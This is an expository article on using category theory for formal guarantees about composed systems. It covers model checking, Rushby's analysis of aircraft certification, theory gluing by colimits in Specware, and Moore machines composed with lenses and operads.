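# Category Theory and Formal Guarantees for Interacting Software and AI Components

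## Components, interfaces and formal guarantees

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about things that compose. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have used it to specify systems of interacting parts and to derive facts about a whole system from facts about its parts and how they connect. A part, or *component*, is anything in the system that someone can describe on its own, such as a program, a device, a neural network, an AI agent or a tool that an agent calls. Its *interface* is the set of inputs and outputs that its designers declare for interacting with anything else, though real components also affect one another in undeclared ways.

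### Model, specification and proof

A formal guarantee starts with a *model*, a mathematical description of the system that usually gives its possible states and the rules for moving between them. It also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must never do, such as "the two traffic lights are never green together". The guarantee is a proof that every behaviour the model allows satisfies the specification, whereas testing checks only some behaviours. For many models, a program called a model checker can search for violations automatically. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the specification.

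In *Composing Safe Systems* (2011), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, analyzes a small example, the self-checking pair, which is common in safety-critical equipment. Two identical processors perform the same calculation, a checker compares the results, and the pair shuts down if they differ. In Rushby's model, a distributor sends an input *x* to both processors, and each processor computes a function *f*. The distributor and the processors can all fail and deliver wrong values, but for simplicity the checker never fails. The specification is that whenever the fault flag is down, the output equals *f*(*x*), the value a faultless processor would have computed. When Rushby tested this specification with a model checker, it produced a counterexample. He added an assumption that excluded the counterexample and ran the model checker again, repeating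 the process until the proof succeeded with four assumptions.

He had expected one of them, that two faulty processors must not agree on the same wrong answer. Another was less expected. The distributor may send a wrong value *y* to one healthy processor and a different wrong value *z* to the other, and if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*z*), the results agree and the error goes undetected. Having each processor send the checker its input along with its output removes this case. A faulty processor could also happen to agree with a healthy one that received a wrong value, but this requires two faults at once and may be improbable enough to accept. The remaining assumption is that the distributor never sends the same wrong value to both processors, which anyone who uses the device has to justify by other means. If the hardware meets these conditions, the output is correct whenever the flag is down.

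The proof concerns only the model, so it cannot establish whether they hold of the hardware. Rushby's example shows how easily a model can differ from the hardware. An analyst who made the model more concrete by replacing *f* with *x* + 1 would have missed the case *f*(*y*) = *f*(*z*), because *x* + 1 gives different results for different inputs, and the weakness would have stayed in the design. The distributor can be as simple as a solder joint between two wires. A joint can add resistance and lower the voltage, and then one processor may read a 1 where the other reads a 0. The natural model, in which the joint delivers one value to both ends, leaves out this fault.

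The specification can also be wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, distinguishes correctness, which engineers judge against the written requirements, from perfection, which they would have to judge against the requirements that should have been written. A fuel-management program may pump fuel between tanks exactly as specified, even though the specification fails to account for the aircraft's balance or the engines' fuel supply. Because companies do not publish their internal data, Rushby relied mainly on incident reports and anecdotal evidence. He concluded that essentially all failures of flight software up to that time came from flawed requirements, and none from programming errors. If he was even roughly right, proving that the software met its written requirements would have prevented few of those failures.

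In *Compositional Thinking in Cyberphysical Systems Theory*, Bakirtzis, Subrahmanian and Fleming (2021) recall the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's saying about putting systems together: get the physics right, and the rest is mathematics. Category theory is part of the mathematics and does not establish whether the physics is right.

### The cost of checking the whole

Suppose a system has ten components with 100 states each. Each state of the whole system combines one state from every component, so there are up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A checker that examined a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Computer scientists call this the state-space explosion. The total grows faster with the number of components than with the number of states in each. *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) starts from ten processes with ten states each, which give 10¹⁰ joint states.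 Doubling the number of states in every process raises the total to about 10¹³, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 10²⁰.

These figures are upper limits, because components that wait for one another never reach many of the combinations. Symbolic methods, which work on a compact description of a whole set of states at once, have handled some models with as many as 10¹²⁰ states. The difficulty now arises in larger systems, but in *Scalable Formal Verification of Modular Concurrent Systems*, Khlifa, Abid and colleagues (2025) still describe it as a pressing problem, especially in modular architectures.

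Ten components with 100 states each have only 1,000 states in total when examined separately, so checking them one at a time is much easier than checking the whole system. *Compositional model checking* (Clarke, Long and McMillan, 1989) proposes checking properties of the components, then deducing properties of the system from them. It also identifies the main obstacle, which is that a property that holds for a component alone often fails when the component runs alongside others. For example, a program that answers every request within a second when it runs alone may take longer when another program is using the processor. Checking only those 1,000 states leaves out how the components affect each other, so any method that relies on this check must account for those effects.

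### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

Aviation has long experience with safety-critical systems built from components, and its regulators have not been willing to approve a whole system on the basis of its parts alone. Rushby observed in 2011 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also include propellers among the products that can receive a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. Makers of smaller articles can obtain a different authorization, but according to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* this means only that the article meets a minimum performance standard, independently of any aircraft it may be installed in. Installing it requires a separate approval, based on showing that the article meets the requirements of the particular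 aircraft model.

Safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby notes in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no single component makes an airplane safe, though one can easily make it unsafe. Regulators had learned from experience that many hazards arise when systems that their designers thought were separate interact unexpectedly, often because of a fault. In one incident Rushby mentions, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the leading-edge slats, the surfaces at the front of the wing that increase lift at low speed, to retract during takeoff.

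An interface normally describes components that are working. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of Concorde's tyres. Their interfaces with the rest of the aircraft are mechanical, through the wheels and the runway, and thermal, through the heat the tyres give off once the undercarriage is up. An engineer could specify and check everything each side requires of the other. But a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing, and no interface includes this interaction. The hazard might not exist on an aircraft of a different shape, so engineers can identify it only by examining the tyre in its place on the aircraft. Rushby therefore distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they cannot go badly wrong when other things are going wrong.

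Rushby found the argument against modular certification in its most general form compelling, and then looked for a narrower form that would survive it. His candidate was modular certification of software functions that share an onboard computer, provided that mechanisms outside those functions block every path between them except the intended ones, which avionics engineers call *partitioning*. Any proof that combines separate programs depends on some such protection, because it assumes that the programs interact only through explicit means such as shared variables. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby notes that programs can also interact through the resources they share and the physical plant they control. For example, two programs that never exchange a message can still deprive each other of processor time or push the same engine in opposite directions.

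Reasoning about a system through its parts is still worthwhile. Rushby thought that examining everything together was becoming prohibitively expensive, and that the interactions in a modern aircraft might grow too complex for anyone to scrutinise effectively. But a useful theory must describe exactly both the parts and the connections between them.

### Category, functor and colimit

A *category* consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing two arrows when the first ends where the second begins. In programming, data types and the functions between them form a category, with types as objects and functions as arrows, provided that the functions always finish and do nothing except return a result. For example, the function *length* takes a text to its number of characters, and *even* takes a number to true if it is even and to false otherwise. The output type of *length*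 is the input type of *even*, so the two compose to an arrow *even* ∘ *length*, which takes a text to true if it has an even number of characters.

Composition must obey two laws. It must be associative, *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*, so a programmer who chains three functions need not specify which pair to compose first. Every object *A* must also have an identity arrow id_*A*, here the function that returns its input unchanged, such that *f* ∘ id_*A* = *f* and id_*B* ∘ *f* = *f* for every arrow *f* from *A* to *B*.

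Category theory does not model the internal structure of the objects it acts upon, as Bakirtzis (2021) notes in *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*. This suits an engineer who has to use a component without seeing inside it, but it also means that any influence not represented by an arrow, like the path from tyre to fuel tank, is absent from the mathematics.

A *functor* is a translation from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. It assigns to every object *A* an object *F*(*A*) and to every arrow *f* from *A* to *B* an arrow *F*(*f*) from *F*(*A*) to *F*(*B*), in such a way that *F*(id_*A*) = id_*F*(*A*) and

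*F*(*g* ∘ *f*) = *F*(*g*) ∘ *F*(*f*).

Let the arrows of one category be diagrams of boxes joined in a row, and let the arrows of another be functions on numbers. A functor from diagrams to behaviours sends a box labelled "double" to the function *x* ↦ 2*x* and a box labelled "increment" to *x* ↦ *x* + 1. By the equation, the behaviour of the whole is the composite of the behaviours of the parts. So when the output of "double" feeds "increment", the behaviour is *x* ↦ 2*x* + 1, and nobody has to analyse the joined diagram separately. Real systems also have branches and feedback, for which engineers use wiring diagrams, which show exactly which outputs feed which inputs. There too, as Bakirtzis and colleagues stress, the diagram fixes only the connections and a functor assigns the behaviour, so one diagram can carry several kinds of behaviour.

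A *colimit* is the universal way of gluing objects together along the parts they are declared to share. Suppose the specifications for a login service and a billing service both refer to accounts and both use the word "status", which means active or blocked in the login service and paid or overdue in the billing service. The designers declare a shared vocabulary that contains only "account". Gluing the specifications along this vocabulary produces one specification with a single notion of account, two notions of status, and all the requirements of both services. Combining the specifications without declaring anything shared would leave two unrelated notions of account, and merging all terms with the same name would confuse the two meanings of "status".

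Let *S*₀ be the shared vocabulary, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the two specifications, and *i* from *S*₀ to *S*₁ and *j* from *S*₀ to *S*₂ the arrows that locate the shared vocabulary in each. The colimit is an object *P* with arrows *p* from *S*₁ and *q* from *S*₂ such that *p* ∘ *i* = *q* ∘ *j*, so both routes from the shared vocabulary into *P* agree. It is universal, meaning that for any object *T* with arrows *u* from *S*₁ and *v* from *S*₂ such that *u* ∘ *i* = *v* ∘ *j*, there is exactly one arrow *w* from *P* to *T* with *w* ∘ *p* = *u* and *w* ∘ *q* = *v*. Because such an arrow exists for every such *T*, *P* contains no identifications or requirements beyond those that follow from the two specifications and their declared overlap.

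### Composable and compositional

Components are *composable* if engineers can join them. In the category of types and functions, one component's output type only has to match the other's input type. Other systems require more. Bakirtzis and colleagues point out that either all the boxes in a diagram must contain the same kind of system, or someone must have worked out what system results from combining two different kinds, such as a differential equation and a state machine.

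A description of systems is *compositional* if facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and their connections. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) describes the composite system as "completely and uniquely determined from its subsystems and their interconnections". Even when parts can be composed, some facts about the whole may not follow from the same facts about the parts. For example, suppose one function cuts any text down to its first ten characters in at most 1 millisecond, then passes the result to a function that sorts characters. Sorting takes up to 50 milliseconds on the longest texts but only 1 millisecond on ten characters, so the pair never takes longer than 2 milliseconds. If the first function is replaced by one that is just as fast but leaves long texts long, the pair may take 51 milliseconds. The parts have the same worst-case times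 in both systems, so those times cannot determine the worst-case time of the whole. However, if the functions run one after the other with the processor to themselves, the total never exceeds the sum of their worst-case times, so an engineer can still calculate an upper limit from the parts.

Rushby uses "composability" to mean that properties already established for components, or for earlier assemblies of them, still hold when someone adds a new component. This is stronger than being able to join the parts. He distinguishes it from compositionality, which means deriving system properties from component properties alone, and he says a framework for building aircraft systems should guarantee both, even in the presence of faults. Composability is a separate requirement because a new component can do harm even when it works as intended. A system that detects and suppresses fires in the cargo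 hold reduces one hazard, but the designers must then consider what new hazards it brings to the aircraft, which they have time to do while the aircraft is still being designed.

Software systems often admit new components while they run, which leaves little time to recheck the whole system. Anyone who wants guarantees for such a system needs to know when guarantees about the components, together with how the components connect, imply a guarantee about the whole. They also need to know whether that guarantee still holds when someone adds a component while the system is running.

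## Specifications as theories that are glued together

Category theory entered software specification in the 1970s, when Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall began to treat specifications as logical theories. Goguen had argued in a 1973 paper on general systems theory that colimits are the way to compose systems of any kind. *Specware* (Srinivas and Jüllig, 1994) traces combining theories by colimit to Clear, a specification language that Burstall and Goguen described in 1977. As with the login and billing services, the colimit is the specification of the whole system, and whatever follows from it is true of any system that satisfies it.

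### Theories and translations

A theory consists of a vocabulary, which names some types of things and some operations or relations on them, and a list of axioms in that vocabulary. Its theorems are all the sentences that follow from the axioms. Smith (2006), in *Composition by Colimit and Formal Software Development*, gives the theory of partial orders as an example. It has one type, *E*, one relation, le, and three axioms:

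- *x* le *x*.
- If *x* le *y* and *y* le *z*, then *x* le *z*.
- If *x* le *y* and *y* le *x*, then *x* = *y*.

An arrow from one theory to another, or *theory morphism*, translates the vocabulary of the first theory so that each of its axioms becomes a theorem of the second. Sending *E* to the integers and le to ≤ gives an arrow from the theory of partial orders to the theory of the integers, because all three translated axioms are provable there. Sending le to < does not, because reflexivity becomes *x* < *x*, which is false.

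An arrow carries every theorem of the first theory to a theorem of the second, although the definition mentions only axioms. This is because a proof from the first theory's axioms can be translated line by line into a proof that starts from theorems of the second. Anything proved about all partial orders therefore holds for the integers without a new proof. Following one translation with another gives a third translation, so theories and their translations form a category.

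Colimits in this category are easy to compute. A program collects the symbols of all the theories, at first treating symbols from different theories as distinct even if they have the same name, and then merges two symbols whenever an arrow sends one to the other. Each resulting group becomes one symbol of the glued theory, whose axioms are the translated axioms of all the parts. According to Smith, the running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input.

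### A sender and a receiver that share a channel

Suppose a messaging system has a sender and a receiver connected by a channel. All three theories contain the types Message and Time, with time in seconds and the usual order and addition. Each relation in the table holds between a message and a time. For example, enter(*m*, *t*) means that message *m* enters the channel at time *t*.

| Theory | Relations | Axioms |
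|---|---|---|
| Channel | enter, leave | If enter(*m*, *t*), then leave(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 3. |
| Sender | submit, send, leave | If submit(*m*, *t*), then send(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 1. If send(*m*, *t*), then leave(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 3. |
| Receiver | enter, receive, display | If enter(*m*, *t*), then receive(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 3. If receive(*m*, *t*), then display(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 2. |

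The sender theory uses "send" for a message entering the channel, and the receiver theory uses "receive" for a message leaving it. The arrow from Channel to Sender takes "enter" to "send" and "leave" to "leave". The arrow from Channel to Receiver takes "enter" to "enter" and "leave" to "receive". Both arrows satisfy the definition because each larger theory has the translated channel axiom among its axioms.

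The three theories have eight relation symbols between them. Merging along the arrows puts the two copies of "enter" together with "send", and the two copies of "leave" together with "receive", while "submit" and "display" stay as they are. This leaves four relations. The three versions of the channel axiom become the same sentence, so the glued theory has three axioms about messages:

1. If submit(*m*, *t*), then enter(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 1.
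2. If enter(*m*, *t*), then leave(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 3.
3. If leave(*m*, *t*), then display(*m*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 2.

Suppose a user submits *m* at time *t*. By axiom 1, *m* enters the channel at some time *u* ≤ *t* + 1. By axiom 2, it leaves at some time *v* ≤ *u* + 3 ≤ *t* + 4. By axiom 3, the receiver displays it at some time *w* ≤ *v* + 2 ≤ *t* + 6. Every submitted message therefore appears within six seconds.

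This theorem cannot be proved in either the sender theory or the receiver theory alone. The sender theory has no symbol for displaying a message, and adding one would not help, because the sender's axioms hold in a system that discards messages as they leave the channel. The receiver's axioms hold in a system where submitted messages never enter the channel.

The sender theory proves by itself that a submitted message leaves the channel within four seconds. This remains a theorem after gluing, so an engineer can derive the six-second limit from it and axiom 3 alone. If someone later glues on a theory of message logging, the proof of the limit still holds, because extra axioms never invalidate a proof in ordinary logic. Theorems therefore automatically satisfy Rushby's composability, which requires established properties to survive the addition of a component. However, this guarantee covers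 only the written requirements, and the new axioms may contradict the old ones.

### When the axioms conflict

Consider a theory whose only axiom is that the receiver displays some message at some time, and another whose only axiom is that it never displays any message. Each is consistent. Gluing them along the relation "display" gives a theory with two axioms:

- display(*m*, *t*) for some *m* and *t*.
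- not display(*m*, *t*) for all *m* and *t*.

In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so this theory proves both that every submitted message appears within one second and that none does. Every theorem of the parts is still a theorem here, but these theorems are useless as guarantees because no system satisfies the axioms.

A contradiction is harder to see in larger theories. Kestrel Institute's *Specware Language Manual* (1998) glues a theory of sets to a theory of sequences so that both describe the same collections of the bits 0 and 1. Order does not matter in a set, so the collection of 0 and 1 equals the collection of 1 and 0. Two sequences are equal only if they have the same elements in the same order, so 0 = 1, which contradicts an axiom in the theory of bits that 0 and 1 are different.

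No general procedure can decide whether such a theory is consistent. A theorem prover may find a contradiction, but failing to find one does not prove that the theory is consistent. As the manual explains, a developer can show consistency by implementing the theory in terms of simpler ones already known to be consistent.

Even a consistent theory can be impossible to satisfy in practice. Suppose one team requires a valve to be open whenever an alarm sounds, and another requires it to be closed whenever the alarm sounds. The two requirements are consistent because both hold if the alarm never sounds, which is a theorem of the glued theory. If the alarm responds to fires, though, no valve design can make that theorem true. This specification would pass a consistency check, so engineers also need to ask whether the components control everything that the theorems constrain.

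### Components with changing state

In the messaging example, every relation includes time. Temporal logic instead expresses time with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In *Temporal theories as modularisation units for concurrent system specification*, Fiadeiro and Maibaum combine this logic with Burstall and Goguen's approach. They specify each component with a temporal theory, and the interactions between components with arrows between the theories.

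Suppose the sender keeps a counter, and each send action adds one to it. To prove that the counter never goes down, an engineer has to know that nothing else changes it. The sender theory therefore includes a *locality axiom*, under which only the sender's own actions can change the counter. An arrow must also turn this axiom into a theorem, which restricts the theories that the sender can be part of. *Composition of Reactive System* (Lano, Bicarregui and colleagues, 1997) shows that a larger theory may not add a new action that writes to the counter, unless that action always happens together with one of the sender's actions that already writes to it. If another component could reset the counter independently, there would be no arrow from the sender theory to the theory of the whole. Locality plays the same role in the logic as partitioning does on an aircraft computer, but the implementation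 still has to enforce it.

Fiadeiro and Maibaum also developed a design language called CommUnity. According to its website, *CommUnity*, it began as a language for parallel programs in the style of Unity, an earlier notation, but with components that interact by sharing actions. For example, a designer can make the sender's "send" and the channel's "accept" a single action, which happens only when both components are ready for it. The designer describes these connections separately from the computations inside the components. In *Categorical semantics of parallel program design*, Fiadeiro and Maibaum (1997) showed that this kind of design obeys the laws that Goguen had formulated for systems in general. Ling (2007) points out that CommUnity could compose component specifications into a system specification but had no way to specify changes to the architecture.

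*Composition and Refinement of Behavioral Specifications*, by Pavlovic and Smith of the Kestrel Institute, extends theories in another way, to "evolving specifications", which are state machines with a theory attached to each state. Smith later used them to impose a security policy on an existing program. The policy forbids a process from sending messages once it has read a particular file. The program reads the file if a variable *c* is 0, then sends a message in either case. Gluing the policy onto this program produces one that records whether it has read the file and, if it has, aborts instead of sending the message.

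The new program satisfies the policy but no longer always sends the message. Smith suggests ranking requirements, so that a program may violate one as long as it satisfies another of higher rank. He concedes that this is weak, because a program could then satisfy the higher requirement and never the lower one. In practice, he would design for the basic functions first and then add the overriding policies, so that each policy removes only the behaviour that conflicts with it. He warns that this suits code of unknown origin better than custom-written software, whose programmers ought to look for a design that meets both kinds of requirement.

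### Using the same method in different logics

First-order logic is enough to specify partial orders, but the sender's counter needs temporal logic. In *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall complained of a "population explosion" of logics in computer science and proposed a general definition of a logical system, so that researchers would not have to rebuild the theory of gluing for each one. According to the category theory wiki nLab, such a system, called an *institution*, has four parts: vocabularies with translations between them, the sentences of each vocabulary, the structures that interpret it, and a relation of satisfaction between structures and sentences.

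The main requirement is that truth does not depend on notation. Let σ be a translation from a vocabulary Σ to a vocabulary Σ′, let φ be a sentence of Σ, and let *M*′ be a structure for Σ′. Write *M*′|σ for what remains of *M*′ when one looks only at the things that Σ can name. The requirement is that

*M*′ satisfies σ(φ) if and only if *M*′|σ satisfies φ.

In the messaging system, *M*′ could be a complete record of when messages were submitted, when they were sent and when they left the channel. Deleting the submissions and renaming "send" to "enter" gives a record in the channel's vocabulary. The channel axiom is true of this shorter record exactly when its translation is true of the full one. We can therefore safely check a component's requirements against the component's part of a larger system. In any institution whose vocabularies have colimits, the theories also have colimits.

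The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* notes that logicians who work on proofs have long criticised the concept of an institution for its emphasis on structures and satisfaction. Srinivas and Jüllig needed only the proof side to generate code, so they used *entailment systems*. These replace satisfaction with a relation of logical consequence, which must still hold after translation and when premises are added.

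### Specware

The Kestrel Institute built these ideas into Specware, a tool for developing programs from specifications. The user writes theories and connects them by arrows, and Specware computes the colimit. The user then *refines* the result, replacing abstract notions with more concrete ones until Specware can generate code. For example, Smith refines sets of numbers from 1 to 32 into strings of 32 bits. The empty set becomes a string of zeros, union becomes bitwise OR, and intersection becomes bitwise AND. Once someone has proved that the bit strings satisfy the axioms for sets, a colimit can substitute them for such sets in any specification.

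Developers can also refine the parts of a specification separately and combine the results, as long as the refinements agree on whatever the parts share. Srinivas and Jüllig found this condition hard to check directly, so in Specware the developer supplies arrows between the refinements to make the agreement explicit. Smith says that Specware uses no deep results of category theory. The categories organise specifications and refinements on a large scale, and most of the detailed design work is ordinary logic inside individual theories.

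Boeing tried Specware on a problem of realistic size. Healy (1999), in *Industrial application*, reported that his colleague Keith Williamson had used it to generate a fairly large program that places electrical equipment in an airliner to minimise the wiring. According to Williamson (2001), in *Systems Synthesis*, the team often did the correctness proofs by hand. When requirements changed, they edited the specifications and replayed the derivation instead of editing the code. Healy and Williamson (2000), in *Applying Category Theory to Derive Engineering Software from Encoded Knowledge*, thought that industrial feasibility had been demonstrated but that the technology needed more development before it would be generally usable.

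Williamson lists several other applications of Specware. Kestrel used it for military logistics schedulers and for a provably correct part of the Java bytecode verifier, which checks Java programs before they run. At Motorola, Peter White used it to specify and partly design a secure operating system kernel, though he did not generate the code with it.

The US National Security Agency also sponsored a comparison with conventional development, which Williamson describes at second hand. Two contractor teams received the same requirements for a card-key entry system, some of them deliberately ambiguous. One team used Specware, and the other followed a conventional process rated highly for maturity. The Specware team took four months, and its system correctly decided whether to admit someone 77% of the time. The other team took two months and reached 56%. Much of the Specware team's shortfall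 came from misreading an ambiguous requirement, and the evaluators judged that one simple change to an abstract specification would raise its score to 98%. The other team's system would have needed costly rework to gain more than a few percentage points.

This was a single trial with one team on each side, and Williamson was seeking support for further work on Specware. The study concluded that the Specware approach was far better but not mature enough for wide use. Williamson's open questions included whether the theorem provers were effective enough and whether the method would scale to large applications.

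### Requirements and behaviours

Gluing the sender theory to the receiver theory combines requirements, which many different programs might satisfy. It does not build a sender or a receiver, or calculate what any particular pair of programs will do. In *Sheaf Semantics for Concurrent Interacting Objects*, Goguen starts instead from behaviours, describing a component by all the observations someone could make of it over each stretch of time. The behaviour of a system is then a *limit*, the dual of a colimit. It consists of every way of choosing one behaviour for each component so that the choices agree wherever the components are connected.

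One of his components is an inverter, a circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose an engineer connects its output to its input. If the inverter acts instantly, the value on the wire would have to be its own opposite, so the system has no behaviour, just as no system satisfies an inconsistent theory. If the inverter takes one time step to respond, the system has two possible behaviours, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …, depending on the starting value.

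A theory morphism from a part to the whole gives a map between behaviours in the opposite direction, which restricts any system that satisfies the whole theory to one that satisfies the part. A system satisfies the glued messaging theory exactly when its sending side satisfies the sender theory and its receiving side satisfies the receiver theory, with the same channel in both.

Both sides have to satisfy their theories while they run together. If competition for a processor makes the receiver take three seconds to display a message instead of two, the system no longer satisfies the glued theory. The six-second limit is still a theorem of that theory, but a message may take seven seconds to appear. An engineer has to compose the machines themselves to find out what the programs do together.

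## Wiring diagrams and the behaviour of the whole

Composing programs requires a rule, called a *compositional semantics*, that takes the programs and their connections and returns one combined program. For machines that run in steps, two short formulas define the rule.

### Moore machines and lenses

A *Moore machine* consists of a set *S* of states, a set *A* of inputs, a set *O* of outputs and two functions:

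- *v* from *S* to *O* gives the output in each state.
- *u* from *S* × *A* to *S* gives the next state from the current state and the input.

The pair (*A*, *O*) is the machine's interface. A parity counter, for example, has 0 and 1 as its only states, inputs and outputs. Its output is its state, *v*(*s*) = *s*, and its next state is *u*(*s*, *a*) = *s* + *a*, where 1 + 1 = 0. An input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. A counter that starts at 0 therefore outputs 0 after an even number of 1s and 1 after an odd number.

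Because the output depends only on the state, an input can affect the output only from the next step onwards. In Mealy machines, the output also depends directly on the current input. To connect these machines, D'Angelo had to extend the usual wiring diagrams (*Wiring diagrams for Mealy machines*, 2024).

Now put one or more Moore machines in a box that has its own interface. Let *A*₁ and *O*₁ be the combined inputs and outputs of the machines, and let *A*₂ and *O*₂ be the inputs and outputs of the box. A wiring has to fix what the box outputs and what each machine receives, so it consists of two functions:

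- *w* from *O*₁ to *O*₂ carries outputs outward.
- *w*♯ from *O*₁ × *A*₂ to *A*₁ carries inputs inward. It can use the machines' outputs as well as the box's input, because one machine's output may be another's input.

A pair of functions like this is a *lens* from (*A*₁, *O*₁) to (*A*₂, *O*₂). Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write three basic wirings as lenses:

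| Wiring | Outward function *w* | Inward function *w*♯ |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (*o*₁, *o*₂) ↦ (*o*₁, *o*₂) | ((*o*₁, *o*₂), (*a*₁, *a*₂)) ↦ (*a*₁, *a*₂) |
| Cascade | ((*o*₁, *m*), *o*₂) ↦ (*o*₁, *o*₂) | (((*o*₁, *m*), *o*₂), *a*) ↦ (*a*, (*m*, *a*)) |
| Feedback | (*m*, *o*) ↦ *o* | ((*m*, *o*), *a*) ↦ (*a*, *m*) |

In the parallel wiring, two machines run without affecting each other. In the cascade, the first machine outputs *o*₁ and *m*. The value *m* stays inside the box and goes to the second machine, which also receives the outside input *a*. In the feedback wiring, a single machine outputs *m* and *o*, and *m* returns as part of its input.

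All three only copy, drop and redirect values. A wiring diagram can depict exactly the lenses that are limited to these operations, while a general lens may also calculate with the values.

### Composing lenses

Lenses compose. If *t* and *t*♯ form a lens from (*A*₂, *O*₂) to (*A*₃, *O*₃), the composite lens from (*A*₁, *O*₁) to (*A*₃, *O*₃) has the functions

*o*₁ ↦ *t*(*w*(*o*₁)) and (*o*₁, *a*₃) ↦ *w*♯(*o*₁, *t*♯(*w*(*o*₁), *a*₃)).

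Outputs pass outward through *w* and then *t*. Inputs pass inward through *t*♯ and then *w*♯.

A Moore machine is itself a lens, from (*S*, *S*) to (*A*, *O*), with *v* as its outward function and *u* as its inward function. Composing it with a wiring produces another Moore machine with the same states. In state *s*, with outside input *a*, this machine has

output *w*(*v*(*s*)) and next state *u*(*s*, *w*♯(*v*(*s*), *a*)).

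The machine produces an output, the wiring combines that output with the outside input to form the machine's input, and the machine updates.

To connect two machines, we first place them side by side, so that a joint state is a pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) and each machine updates on its own input. We then compose with the wiring. For the cascade, if the first machine's output in state *s*₁ is (*o*₁, *m*), the next joint state is

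(*u*₁(*s*₁, *a*), *u*₂(*s*₂, (*m*, *a*))).

With feedback, if the machine's output in state *s* is (*m*, *o*), the next state is *u*(*s*, (*a*, *m*)). Since *m* depends only on *s*, it is available before the update, so there is always exactly one next state. Goguen's delayed inverter is a Moore machine, but his instant inverter is not, because it has no behaviour when its output is fed back as its input.

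This convenience comes from assuming that all the machines take their steps together. If network messages arrive after varying delays, the designer has to model the delays, for example by making the network a component too.

### Two counters in a cascade

Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, connect two parity counters in a simpler cascade, where the outside input goes only to the first counter. The first counter's output is the second counter's input, and the box displays both outputs in reverse order. If the outputs are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the lens is

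*w*(*b*₁, *b*₂) = (*b*₂, *b*₁) and *w*♯((*b*₁, *b*₂), *a*) = (*a*, *b*₁).

The formula for the next state takes the pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) to (*s*₁ + *a*, *s*₂ + *s*₁), again with 1 + 1 = 0. The display shows *s*₂ followed by *s*₁, which we can read as a binary number.

| State (*s*₁, *s*₂) | Number displayed | Next number on input 1 | Next number on input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
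| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

While the input stays 1, the machine counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and returns to 0. Libkind and Myers describe it as a counter modulo 4, as does Corfield (2025) in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*. But a counter should keep its value when the input is 0, whereas this machine switches between 1 and 3 because the second counter adds the first counter's output at every step, whether or not a new 1 has arrived.

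This can be fixed in Capucci and Myers's cascade, because it also sends the outside input to the second machine. If we replace the second counter with one that flips only when both of its inputs are 1, its next state becomes *s*₂ + *s*₁*a*. The combined machine still counts correctly on input 1, and it now keeps its state on input 0. Both original counters worked as described, and the mistake was in how they were connected.

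### Operads and their algebras

The box containing the two counters can go inside a larger box with other machines. An *operad* describes all the ways of combining systems, including nesting them. It has a collection of interfaces and, for each list of interfaces *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ and each interface *J*, a collection of operations. Each operation combines *n* systems with interfaces *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ into one system with interface *J*. If the result of one operation has an interface that another operation takes as an input, the first can be plugged into the second. This nesting is associative, and every interface has an identity operation that leaves a single system unchanged.

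The operad contains ways of combining systems but no systems. An *algebra* of the operad supplies them. It assigns to each interface *I* a set 𝒮(*I*) of systems with that interface, and to each operation *w* a function

𝒮(*w*) from 𝒮(*I*₁) × … × 𝒮(*I*ₙ) to 𝒮(*J*).

These functions must respect nesting, meaning that a nested operation gives the same system as combining the parts one level at a time. For Moore machines, 𝒮(*A*, *O*) contains every machine with inputs *A* and outputs *O*, and 𝒮(*w*) places the machines side by side and composes them with the lens. This respects nesting because lens composition is associative.

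One operad can have many algebras. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, define one for general differential equations and another for linear ones. Their example is a system of tanks connected by pipes. Suppose each of two well-mixed tanks holds 100 litres of salt water, and 10 litres flow through it every minute. If the first tank contains *x*₁ kilograms of salt and receives *a* kilograms a minute, then

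d*x*₁/d*t* = *a* − *x*₁/10,

and its output is *x*₁/10 kilograms a minute. The second tank obeys the same equation with its own input. Connecting them with the wiring we used for the two parity counters makes the first tank's output the second tank's input, so

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₁/10 − *x*₂/10.

Someone who proposes a new algebra has to show that it respects nesting for every wiring diagram, and there are infinitely many. For differential equations, *Operads of Wiring Diagrams* (2015) builds the whole algebra from four fairly simple operations, which reduces the proof to one condition about a system with two feedback loops.

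### Systems as arrows

Another tradition treats each system as an arrow in a category, from an input interface to an output interface. Composing two arrows connects the systems in series, and a second operation, the monoidal product, places systems side by side. A category with such a product, in which we can also swap the two sides, is a *symmetric monoidal category*.

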